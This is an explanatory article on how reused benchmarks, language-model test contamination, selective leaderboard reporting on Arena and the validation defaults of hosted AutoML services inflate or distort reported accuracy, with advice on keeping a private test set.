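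Kaggle scores every submission on both the public and private parts of the test set, so its records show how much participants overfit the public part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each, 34 of which used accuracy as the score. In 33 of those 34, public and private scores rose together. If participants had mainly been fitting the public part, private scores would have levelled off while public scores kept rising.

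The average difference between public and private accuracy was usually within two points, and it favoured each about equally often. Five contests had larger differences in favour of the public score. The organisers of one hadn't split the data at random. Three others had a public or private part of only 90 to 209 cases. The fifth had about 4,000 test cases, but they were brain recordings from only seven people.

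Roelofs and colleagues then looked for smaller effects. Among the top tenth of submissions in the four busiest contests, two contests showed differences of about one point, in opposite directions. A stricter statistical test usually found more large gaps than chance would produce, so there may have been some mild overfitting. They suggest at least 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum. (The busiest contest, with 35,247 submissions, is hard to interpret because the paper's main text gives it 249,344 public test cases and the appendix gives it 696.)

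This is good evidence that ordinary use of a large test set does little damage, but Kaggle is a favourable setting. Participants know that their score on hidden data will decide the winner, so overfitting the public part of the test set only hurts them. Researchers who report results on a public benchmark are not usually tested a second time on hidden data.

### ImageNet, remade

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues created new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes. The team collected new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could, and scored published models on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images.

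| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (an early neural network) | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet, Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Chance can't explain this, since it would rarely move a score based on 10,000 images by more than a point. The two main remaining explanations are that the models adapted to the old test images and that the new images are harder.

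Each additional point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 more points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. These results count against adaptation as the cause. Adaptation should have made the newest models lose the most, because researchers developed them after years of feedback from the same test.

Recht and colleagues also showed that small changes in how they chose the images had large effects. They asked at least ten online workers to judge whether each image showed its class, and built three ImageNet test sets according to how often the workers said yes. The researchers removed wrongly labelled images from all three.

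| Average share of workers selecting the image | Average change in accuracy from the original test, in points |
|---|---|
| 93% | +2.1 |
| 85% | −3.2 |
| 73% | −11.8 |

The main results use the test set in the last row because its average was closest to the original images' 71%. Workers selected the new images slightly more often than the old ones, yet the models did much worse on the new ones. One possible reason is that with about ten workers per image, some unclear images get high shares by luck. Choosing images by that share would favour these images, which is another case of selection bias.

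A simple model shows how harder images could lower every score without changing the ranking. Each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill, both on a normal scale, and the chance of a right answer depends on skill minus difficulty. If the images become about a third of a unit harder, accuracy falls from 83% to about 73%, from 56% to 43% and from 35% to 24%. These drops are close to the three ImageNet results in the first table. Recht and colleagues offer this kind of model as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

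The experiment doesn't rule out adaptation. If adaptation had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, the ranking would also have stayed the same. But it would be odd for Fisher vectors, which predate the neural networks, to have benefited as much as the latest networks, so harder images are the better explanation for most of the drop.

Years of reuse may have done so little harm for several reasons. Researchers tend to adopt a new method only if it clearly beats the old one, so in effect they follow the Ladder. The models make similar mistakes, so picking the best one inflates its score less. Schneider and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that overfitting a reused test set is harder when there are many classes. The coin-toss trick, for example, depends on having only two classes, because ruling out one answer in 1,000 still leaves 999.

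### When a language model has read the test

Kaggle participants learned about the test labels only through their scores. Language models can be exposed to test data more directly, because developers train them on vast amounts of web text that may include a benchmark's questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination.

Splitting a published test set again doesn't help if the model has already been trained on it. Suppose a user downloads 1,000 benchmark questions, fine-tunes a language model on 800 of them and tests it on the other 200. The model's earlier training data may have included all 1,000. Cross-validation has the same problem, since every fold may contain questions from that earlier training. If so, the held-out and cross-validation scores will both be too high, as they are when a data set contains duplicates.

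In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on web text to which they had added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. The models had to write out a solution instead of picking one from a list.

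Models trained on up to ten copies solved hardly any more problems than uncontaminated models, but those trained on about 100 copies solved nearly all of them. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text. When the researchers reworded the questions or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to almost zero, so the models had memorised the solutions without learning mathematics they could apply to other problems.

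Several other conditions changed the size of the effect:

- Training for longer on new text weakened it, because the test questions became a smaller share of the total.
- Making the model's output more random cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. One wrong word can derail a memorised solution, especially a long one.
- Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training questions improved the models' predictions of the test solutions if they had seen fewer than ten copies, but made them worse if they had seen more. The heavily contaminated models apparently forgot some of what they had memorised.

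The third result means that even a properly separated training set can make a contaminated model's test score misleading. But the largest model in the study was tiny by current standards, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. A leading model might need far fewer than 100 copies, though its much larger training set would also dilute them.

The study also found an error in a popular scoring program that had marked about 30% of the benchmark's own solutions wrong. Scoring errors, as well as contamination, can make a published score far off.

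### How researchers detect contamination

Developers can search their own training data for benchmark questions. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a family of compact language models, first looks for five-word sequences that training documents share with benchmark questions, giving more weight to rare sequences, and also compares the answers. It then looks for fine-tuning examples that have the same meaning as a benchmark question in different words. An example counts as contaminated only if it also asks for the same thing as the benchmark question, since two independently written questions can cover the same topic.

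Outsiders usually can't see the training data, so they have to test the model itself for signs of contamination. One approach checks whether the model assigns higher probability to the benchmark's text than to similar text it can't have been trained on. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that such signals can be weak in modern models, and that small changes in wording can change the result.

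Another approach compares scores on the original questions with scores on reworded ones. A large drop suggests memorisation, as in the MATH experiment, but rewording can also make a question harder. The lack of a drop doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model trained on several versions of the questions may do equally well on the reworded ones.

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) collects results from 2024 for ten language models and seven multilingual benchmarks. Most of the model-benchmark pairs tested were marked as contaminated. Those models are now old, and a yes-or-no label doesn't measure how much contamination inflated a score.

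A benchmark can also become useless for more than one reason at once. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, was a standard test of whether models can complete programming tasks without help. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it "increasingly contaminated" and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer who hadn't seen the answers would score at most 84%. Contamination can raise a score and faulty tests can lower it, so you can't judge a model by its score alone. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the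 tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too.

### Private and fresh questions

The surest protection is to use questions that nobody has published. The creator of Financial Touchstone, a test of how well models understand company reports, kept the reports, questions and answers off the public web until the test was released. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used it to compare 20 models from ten providers. The study also compared models with different training cutoff dates to check for any remaining contamination. This check is useful but not conclusive, since newer models may score higher simply because they are more capable.

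This protection is temporary. Once the questions are public, developers may include them in the next round of training data. According to the study, a benchmark can become partly contaminated within months.

The questions in a private benchmark can still leak during testing. If a model is available only through its developer's servers, the tester has to send the questions there, and the developer could keep them. The developer wouldn't receive the answers but could have experts write them. A tester can avoid this by running a downloadable model on their own computers, or by getting the developer to agree not to store the questions. Outsiders also can't check a private benchmark for faulty questions like those in SWE-bench Verified.

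The other option is to use fresh questions, which Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, gets from its users. A user enters any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale for such scores, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them. Developers can't memorise all the prompts in advance because new ones arrive every day, but they can still choose which models to enter and which results to publish.

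### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accuse Arena of letting a few large companies do this on a grand scale. They analysed data on two million votes and 243 models. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private versions that Meta was testing before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. The companies didn't have to publish the scores of versions they decided not to release. (Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.)

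In one simulation, the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points above the average. (A summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten versions.) Arena replied that the gain in such a simulation depends on how much the versions differ, and that the researchers had chosen that amount arbitrarily. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the effect disappears as new votes come in.

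These figures measure different things. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about six points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high by luck. Arena's 11 points are close to that, and fresh votes remove this kind of error. But the versions in the simulation differed in quality, so most of the winner's lead would remain after fresh votes. Its score would then be about right, but a company with 27 attempts would still have an advantage over an equally good company with one. The winning version might also be better only at pleasing Arena's voters.

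Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the live site. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about 20 points, so the difference is within the expected noise, as Arena pointed out. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is slightly larger than noise would usually produce, and it shows how much a company can gain by choosing the better of just two candidates.

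Arena said that any company could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected that Arena's first response had not addressed the main point, that companies could test dozens of versions and reveal only the best score.

Llama 4 raised another problem because its published score came from a version that people could not download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the scored version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and tightened its rules.

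The two sides also disagree about the use of Arena's data for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, because their models took part in so many votes. When Singh's team raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but training on Arena users' prompts could still help a model with similar prompts in the future.

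Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, the score of a model tested before its release remains "preliminary" until the model has collected enough new votes. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. But companies may still test several versions privately and receive the results and conversation data from those tests. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score, including those of unreleased versions. Without those scores, readers can't tell whether a model at the top of the leaderboard was its developer's only attempt or the best of 27.

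## What accuracy do hosted machine-learning services report?

Customers of hosted machine-learning services also often see only the best of many attempts. In what vendors call automated machine learning (AutoML), a customer uploads a table of past cases and names the column to predict. The service tries many algorithms and settings, keeps the best, and returns a model with a score. The serving model is the one that answers the customer's prediction requests.

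*Metrics and validation* from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and *Evaluate automated machine learning experiment results* from Microsoft both define accuracy in the usual way. That definition doesn't specify which rows the service scored, which model made the predictions, or whether the score was also used to help choose that model. Services differ on all three points, and several report the score of a different model from the one they serve.

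### Scores that also chose the model

Azure automated ML, Microsoft's service, picks a validation method by the number of rows. Microsoft's *Set up AutoML training for tabular data*, which covers the current version, gives these defaults:

| Rows uploaded | Rows scored | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | All | Ten-fold cross-validation |
| 1,000 to 20,000 | All | Three-fold cross-validation |
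| Over 20,000 | 10% | One validation split |

Version 1, whose support ended in June 2026, had the same defaults. According to Microsoft's guide to that version, *Configure training, validation, cross-validation, and test data in automated machine learning*, the service computes each metric on every fold and then averages the results.

One extra row at either threshold can make the accuracy estimate lower or less precise. With 999 rows, each model in cross-validation trains on about 900 of them, but with 1,000 rows each trains on only about 667. On the learning curve used earlier, 0.90 − 1/√n, this lowers the expected score by half a point, although the data are no worse. Going from 20,000 rows to 20,001 cuts the number of scored rows from 20,000 to 2,000, which roughly triples the usual margin of error.

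By default, an Azure job can try up to 1,000 combinations of algorithm and settings. It ranks them by a metric that the user picks, such as accuracy, and the winner's score tends to be too high because it is the best of many. A separate test set would avoid this, but Microsoft's *AutoML Classification* lists it as optional, and a user who supplies no test data gets only the score used to pick the winner. In version 1, where support for test data was still a preview feature, the service scored the recommended model on any test data supplied after the search had finished.

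AWS's SageMaker Autopilot ranks candidate models on a leaderboard by a validation metric. In hyperparameter optimisation (HPO) mode, one of its two modes, it runs five-fold cross-validation on data sets of up to 50,000 rows and selects the candidate with the best average result across the five folds.

Its ensembling mode combines several kinds of model:

1. Set aside 20% of the rows as validation data, unless the user supplies some.
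2. Divide the other 80% into folds. For each kind of model, predict every row with a copy that did not train on it.
3. Fit a "stacking" model to these predictions, which learns how much weight to give each kind of model.
4. Return whichever single or stacking model does best on the validation data.

AWS uses "validation dataset" for both the 20% and the folds left out in step 2, so it isn't entirely clear which of them is used to choose the model. In both modes, the service chooses the model by its validation score and doesn't set aside any further rows to test it.

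AWS's *View an Autopilot model performance report* describes the candidates' metrics as "calculated using all of the training data". This could mean training accuracy, which would be nearly worthless, or cross-validated accuracy, which fits the tuning mode's use of cross-validation. The downloadable report gives the number of rows in the evaluation data, which shows whether the service scored all the rows or only a fifth of them.

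An older AWS service, Amazon Machine Learning, trained on the first 70% of the rows by default and scored the model on the rest. If a customer's rows were sorted by date or class, the split was far from random. AWS's *Evaluating ML Models* warns customers of that service against using the score on the "evaluation" data to choose settings, and suggests keeping a third set, called "validation" data, for a final check. In Autopilot, by contrast, AWS uses "validation" for the data used to choose the model.

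### Rows kept back until after the choice

DataRobot, a company that sells an AutoML platform, shows up to three scores for each model. By default it sets aside 20% of the rows as a holdout and divides the rest into five folds. According to its *Data partitioning and validation*, the Validation column shows the score on the first fold only, the Cross-Validation column shows the mean over all five, and the Holdout column shows the score on the holdout rows.

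DataRobot's full search starts with small training samples and a single validation fold to save computing time. With a data set of 5,000 rows, the models train on 800 rows in the first round, then 1,600, then 3,200. Only the best models go through all five folds, so a model that scored poorly in an early round may have no cross-validated score. For data sets of 50,000 rows or more, the user has to request cross-validation, and DataRobot turns it off for data sets above 800 megabytes.

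DataRobot tells users to compare models by the first two columns only and to look at the holdout score after choosing. Its older interface, DataRobot Classic, hides the holdout score behind a padlock icon until then. A user who dislikes the holdout score can still go back and pick another model, but the holdout then becomes more validation data.

Google's AutoML for tables keeps its test set out of the search without relying on the user. Google Cloud's *Data splits for tabular data* describes the default procedure for classification:

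1. Assign 80% of the rows at random to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing.
2. Fit many candidates to the training rows and compare them on the validation rows.
3. Use the best settings to fit an evaluation model to the training and validation rows together.
4. Score the evaluation model on the test rows, which the service has not used until now.
5. Fit the serving model to all the rows, including the test rows.

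The published metrics come from step 4, so the search has not inflated them. They can still mislead because the split is not stratified, so a rare class may be missing from the test set. If 20 of 5,000 rows belong to that class, the test set will contain none of them about 12% of the time.

The same data also always produce the same split, which makes it easier to compare two runs. But a user who keeps retraining with different options and checking the test score is reusing the same 500 rows every time. Google suggests a manual split for users who aren't satisfied with the makeup of the default one, which is good advice when a class is missing but not when the user only wants a better score.

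### The model scored and the model served

Google uses the evaluation model only to produce the score. It trains the serving model on every row, so no uploaded rows are left to test that model on. The published score therefore estimates how well the same procedure does with 90% of the data. With 5,000 rows, the last 500 add less than 0.1 points according to the learning curve, so the score is a good, slightly pessimistic estimate of the serving model's accuracy. But a fault that affects only the final fit wouldn't show up in the score.

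A user who checks the serving model on the 500 test rows will get a training score, because the model has already been trained on those rows.

DataRobot also refits the model before deployment. According to DataRobot's *Model recommendation process*, it takes the most accurate single model, tries a version with fewer features, and keeps the better of the two. It then retrains that model on 100% of the rows with the hyperparameters frozen, so the training data includes the rows used to compute the holdout score. For data sets above 800 megabytes, DataRobot shows no metric scores for a model trained on all the rows.

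Autopilot's tuning mode combines the five models from the winning candidate's cross-validation into an ensemble and serves that without refitting. The leaderboard score is the average of the five models' separate scores, not a score for the ensemble. Each uploaded row helped train four of the five models, so none can test the ensemble fairly. Averaging several models usually gives better predictions than a typical one of them, which may offset some of the selection bias, but the leaderboard doesn't show by how much.

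Microsoft's setup guide does not say whether Azure refits the selected model after cross-validation. This matters with three folds because each model behind the score was trained on only two thirds of the rows. BigML, a smaller service, lets the user either score a model on a random 20% of the rows or run k-fold cross-validation. After cross-validation, the user must also choose which model to deploy.

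Google treats forecasting differently. It splits the rows by time, so the test set covers the last tenth of the period, and it again scores an evaluation model on the test rows. Google then trains the serving model on only the training and validation rows, and uses the test rows to choose that model's checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training.

This choice does not inflate the published score, because that score belongs to the evaluation model. But the service used the test rows to choose the serving model, so that model's score on them would tend to be too high. The serving model also isn't trained on the most recent data. With five years of sales figures, for example, the service uses the last six months only to pick the checkpoint. If customers' habits changed during those months, the service may pick a checkpoint that suits the change, but the model has not trained on it.

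### Scores for image classifiers

Microsoft says Azure Custom Vision, which builds image classifiers, estimates its scores using the images submitted for training. This wording is as ambiguous as Autopilot's. *Model selection metric in Custom Vision* (GGG9), a question on Microsoft's support forum, refers to documentation that attributed the scores to k-fold cross-validation. If that is still true, the scores are much more reliable than training scores.

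Microsoft nevertheless recommends testing with additional images. Each time the user retrains, the service creates a new "iteration" with its own scores, and the user chooses which one to publish. Users often add images between iterations, so a score may rise because the model improved or because the new images are easier.

Custom Vision's main scores are precision and recall, not accuracy. Precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. A model that labels 100 images as dogs and is right about 99 of them has a precision of 99%, even if it missed another 100 dogs. Both scores depend on the confidence threshold for giving a label, which is 50% by default and which users can change.

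Google Cloud's *About data splits for AutoML models* describes a default 80/10/10 split for images, with the final metrics taken from the test images. Oracle's *Custom Model Metrics* lists the scores and the number of test images not used for training. With 1,000 photographs, Google's default would score only 100, while cross-validation would score all of them. A score from Custom Vision could therefore be more precise than Google's, though more easily biased by the user's choices.

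### Five thousand rows, four services

Suppose a user sends the same 5,000 rows to four services and accepts the defaults, using Autopilot in its tuning mode.

| Published score | Rows scored | Rows each scored model learned from | Did the score choose the model? | Model served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, three-fold average | 5,000 | About 3,333 | Yes | The winner, possibly refitted |
| Autopilot, five-fold average | 5,000 | 4,000 | Yes | Ensemble of the five models |
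| DataRobot, five-fold average | 4,000 | 3,200 | Yes | Winner refitted to 5,000 |
| DataRobot, holdout | 1,000 | 3,200 or 4,000 | No | Winner refitted to 5,000 |
| Google, test set | 500 | 4,500 | No | Winner refitted to 5,000 |

(DataRobot's full search retrains the winner on 4,000 rows before the final refit. Its default quick search goes straight from 3,200 to 5,000.)

Suppose Azure reports an accuracy of 89.3%, Autopilot 89.5%, DataRobot 89.0% and 87.8%, and Google 86.8%. The user would probably choose Autopilot and reject Google, even though all four serving models could be right on 88.5% of new cases.

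Training size explains little of the spread, because the expected accuracy on the learning curve rises only from 88.2% with 3,200 rows to 88.5% with 4,500. Selection matters more. Picking the best of 50 equally good settings would raise the winning score on 5,000 rows by about one percentage point if the settings' errors were independent, and by about half a point if those errors had a correlation of 0.75. Selection affects Azure's score, Autopilot's score and DataRobot's cross-validated score, but not Google's.

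Chance affects Google's score the most because the test set has only 500 rows, which gives a 95% margin of plus or minus 2.8 points. A model with a true accuracy of 88.5% would score 86.8% or lower on a test set that size about one time in eight. DataRobot's holdout has a margin of 2.0 points. For the scores on 4,000 or 5,000 rows, the usual formula gives a margin of about one point, which is somewhat too narrow for cross-validation.

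The user can't correct for all this by subtracting a standard amount from each score, because the right amount depends on how many candidates each service tried and how similar the candidates' predictions were. The services also split the rows differently, so they score their models on different cases. DataRobot's cross-validated and holdout scores allow a rough check. They differ by 1.2 points, about one standard error, which is no sign of serious trouble.

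### Early comparisons between services

Google's Prediction API, an early hosted service, gave users even less information about the accuracy it reported. Writing for Google in *Prediction API*, Green (2011) explained that the service searched many algorithms for the one that best matched the user's data. It returned a number called "classificationAccuracy", which Google's *Prediction API . trainedmodels* defines as "an estimate, based on the amount and quality of the training data".

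Google's *Prediction V1.4 / V1.4.1 Reference* gives an example of a confusion matrix, a table of true labels against predicted ones, for a model that identifies languages. Of 12.5 French examples, the model labels 12 correctly and 0.5 as English. The counts can be fractions because Google averaged them over several training runs, which suggests cross-validation or repeated random splits. Overall, the model labels 38 of 42 examples correctly, or about 90%.

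Users couldn't find out whether the same runs had also chosen the algorithm. In its *Developer's Guide*, Google declined to describe how the service worked, saying that it was constantly changing the service. Google shut the service down in April 2018.

In the summer of 2012, BigML hired Nick Wilson to compare its hosted machine-learning service with Google's and Prior Knowledge's. *Machine Learning Throwdown, Part 3* (Wilson, 2012) states that only Google's service reported cross-validation scores, so Wilson ran the same ten-fold cross-validation on all three.

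In *Machine Learning Throwdown, Part 4* (Wilson, 2012), Google's service was most often the most accurate, but on classification problems the gap between the most and least accurate service averaged less than four points. Accuracy varied more across data sets, with the top result ranging from 76% for diabetes to 99% for handwriting. Google's service did very badly on two data sets with missing numbers, probably because it treated the missing numbers as zeros. Prior Knowledge had no results for two other data sets because its service returned errors.

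In *Machine Learning Throwdown, Part 6*, Wilson (2012) admits to probably not being completely unbiased after being paid by BigML. A result that favours a competitor is therefore more believable. But BigML's *Machine Learning Throwdown* (2013) reports that the company later reran the tests with a new version of its product, which averaged many decision trees instead of using one. BigML then had 12 first places to Google's 10.

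BigML had seen the earlier results on the same data before it published the new ones. This probably did little to inflate the new results, since averaging trees is a general method that tends to help on most data. The count of first places is a weak measure because it covers 28 combinations of data set and metric, and one data set could account for several first places.

Configuration can also change a comparison. Dorard (2015), in *Machine Learning Wars*, tested services from Amazon, BigML, Google and PredicSis on data from a Kaggle contest about loan repayment. BigML's single model scored 0.790 at first, then 0.853 after Francisco Martin of BigML suggested treating the yes-or-no outcome as a number. That gain is larger than the average gap between services in Wilson's comparison, although the two comparisons may have used different measures. When a vendor helps set up only its own product,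 part of the product's lead may come from that help.

### A test set of one's own

Wilson's approach put every service on the same footing, but it took ten training runs for each service and data set. A user with enough data can get a fair comparison from one run per service by keeping a private test set. With 6,000 labelled rows, it works like this:

1. Set 1,000 rows aside before uploading anything. Choose them to resemble future cases, which may mean later dates or different customers.
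2. Upload the same 5,000 rows to every service.
3. Let each service search, choose and refit as it normally would. Make any further choices using only the scores it reports on the 5,000.
4. Send the 1,000 rows to each serving model for prediction, without their labels.
5. Compare the predictions with the labels, using the same measure and the same threshold for every service.

This tests the model that will answer real requests and how the service handles missing values and unfamiliar categories. The test works whether the service refitted the model it selected or combined several models, because the service never received the 1,000 labels.

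Of the 6,000 rows, the 1,000 used for testing have to stay out of the upload, because marking them as test data doesn't always keep them out of training. Google lets users mark rows as "TEST" in a column of the table, and DataRobot accepts a custom partition. But for classification, Google refits the serving model to the marked rows, and DataRobot does the same when it trains on 100% of the data. Sending those rows to either serving model would then measure accuracy on data it was trained on. Adding the test images to a Custom Vision training set after looking at the predictions would cause the same problem.

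Using the same test rows for every service also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose service A gets 890 of the 1,000 rows right and service B gets 870. If each had been tested on its own random sample of 1,000 rows, the two-point difference would have a standard error of 1.5 points and could easily be due to chance. When both are tested on the same rows, they are both right or both wrong on most of them, and those rows don't affect the difference. Suppose only A is right on 40 rows and only B is right on 20. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.06 − 0.02²)/√1,000, or about 0.8 points. If the services were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur in just over 1% of comparisons.

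The winner's score is the highest of four, so it is again slightly too high, by up to about a point if the services are equally good. A user who needs an unbiased figure for a contract or a regulator can get one by scoring only the winner on a second private set. If the goal is just to find the best service, the user can ignore this bias and then upload all 6,000 rows for the final model. Based on the learning curve, the extra 1,000 rows add about 0.1 points.

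### Questions to ask about an accuracy figure

Users who can't run their own test can still put these questions to the vendor:

1. **Which rows did the service score, and how many?** A percentage from 100 images needs a much wider margin than one from 5,000 rows.
2. **Had the scored model trained on those rows?** "Based on the training data" can describe a training score or a cross-validated one.
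3. **Did anybody use the score to choose something?** This includes the algorithm, the list of features, the threshold and the checkpoint, and it covers choices by the user as well as by the service.
4. **How many candidates did the service try?** The best of 1,000 needs more suspicion than the best of five, especially on a small data set.
5. **Does the scored model answer the requests?** If the service refits it, the user should ask which rows it adds and whether it changes any settings.
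6. **How did the service split the rows?** Google itself advises against its random default for data that change over time, or for a model that has to work in new stores.
7. **How accurate would a constant guess be?** A sample report from AWS covers 3,333 cases, of which the model classifies 95% correctly. Answering "false" every time would score 86%, and the model misses 27% of the cases whose true answer is "true".
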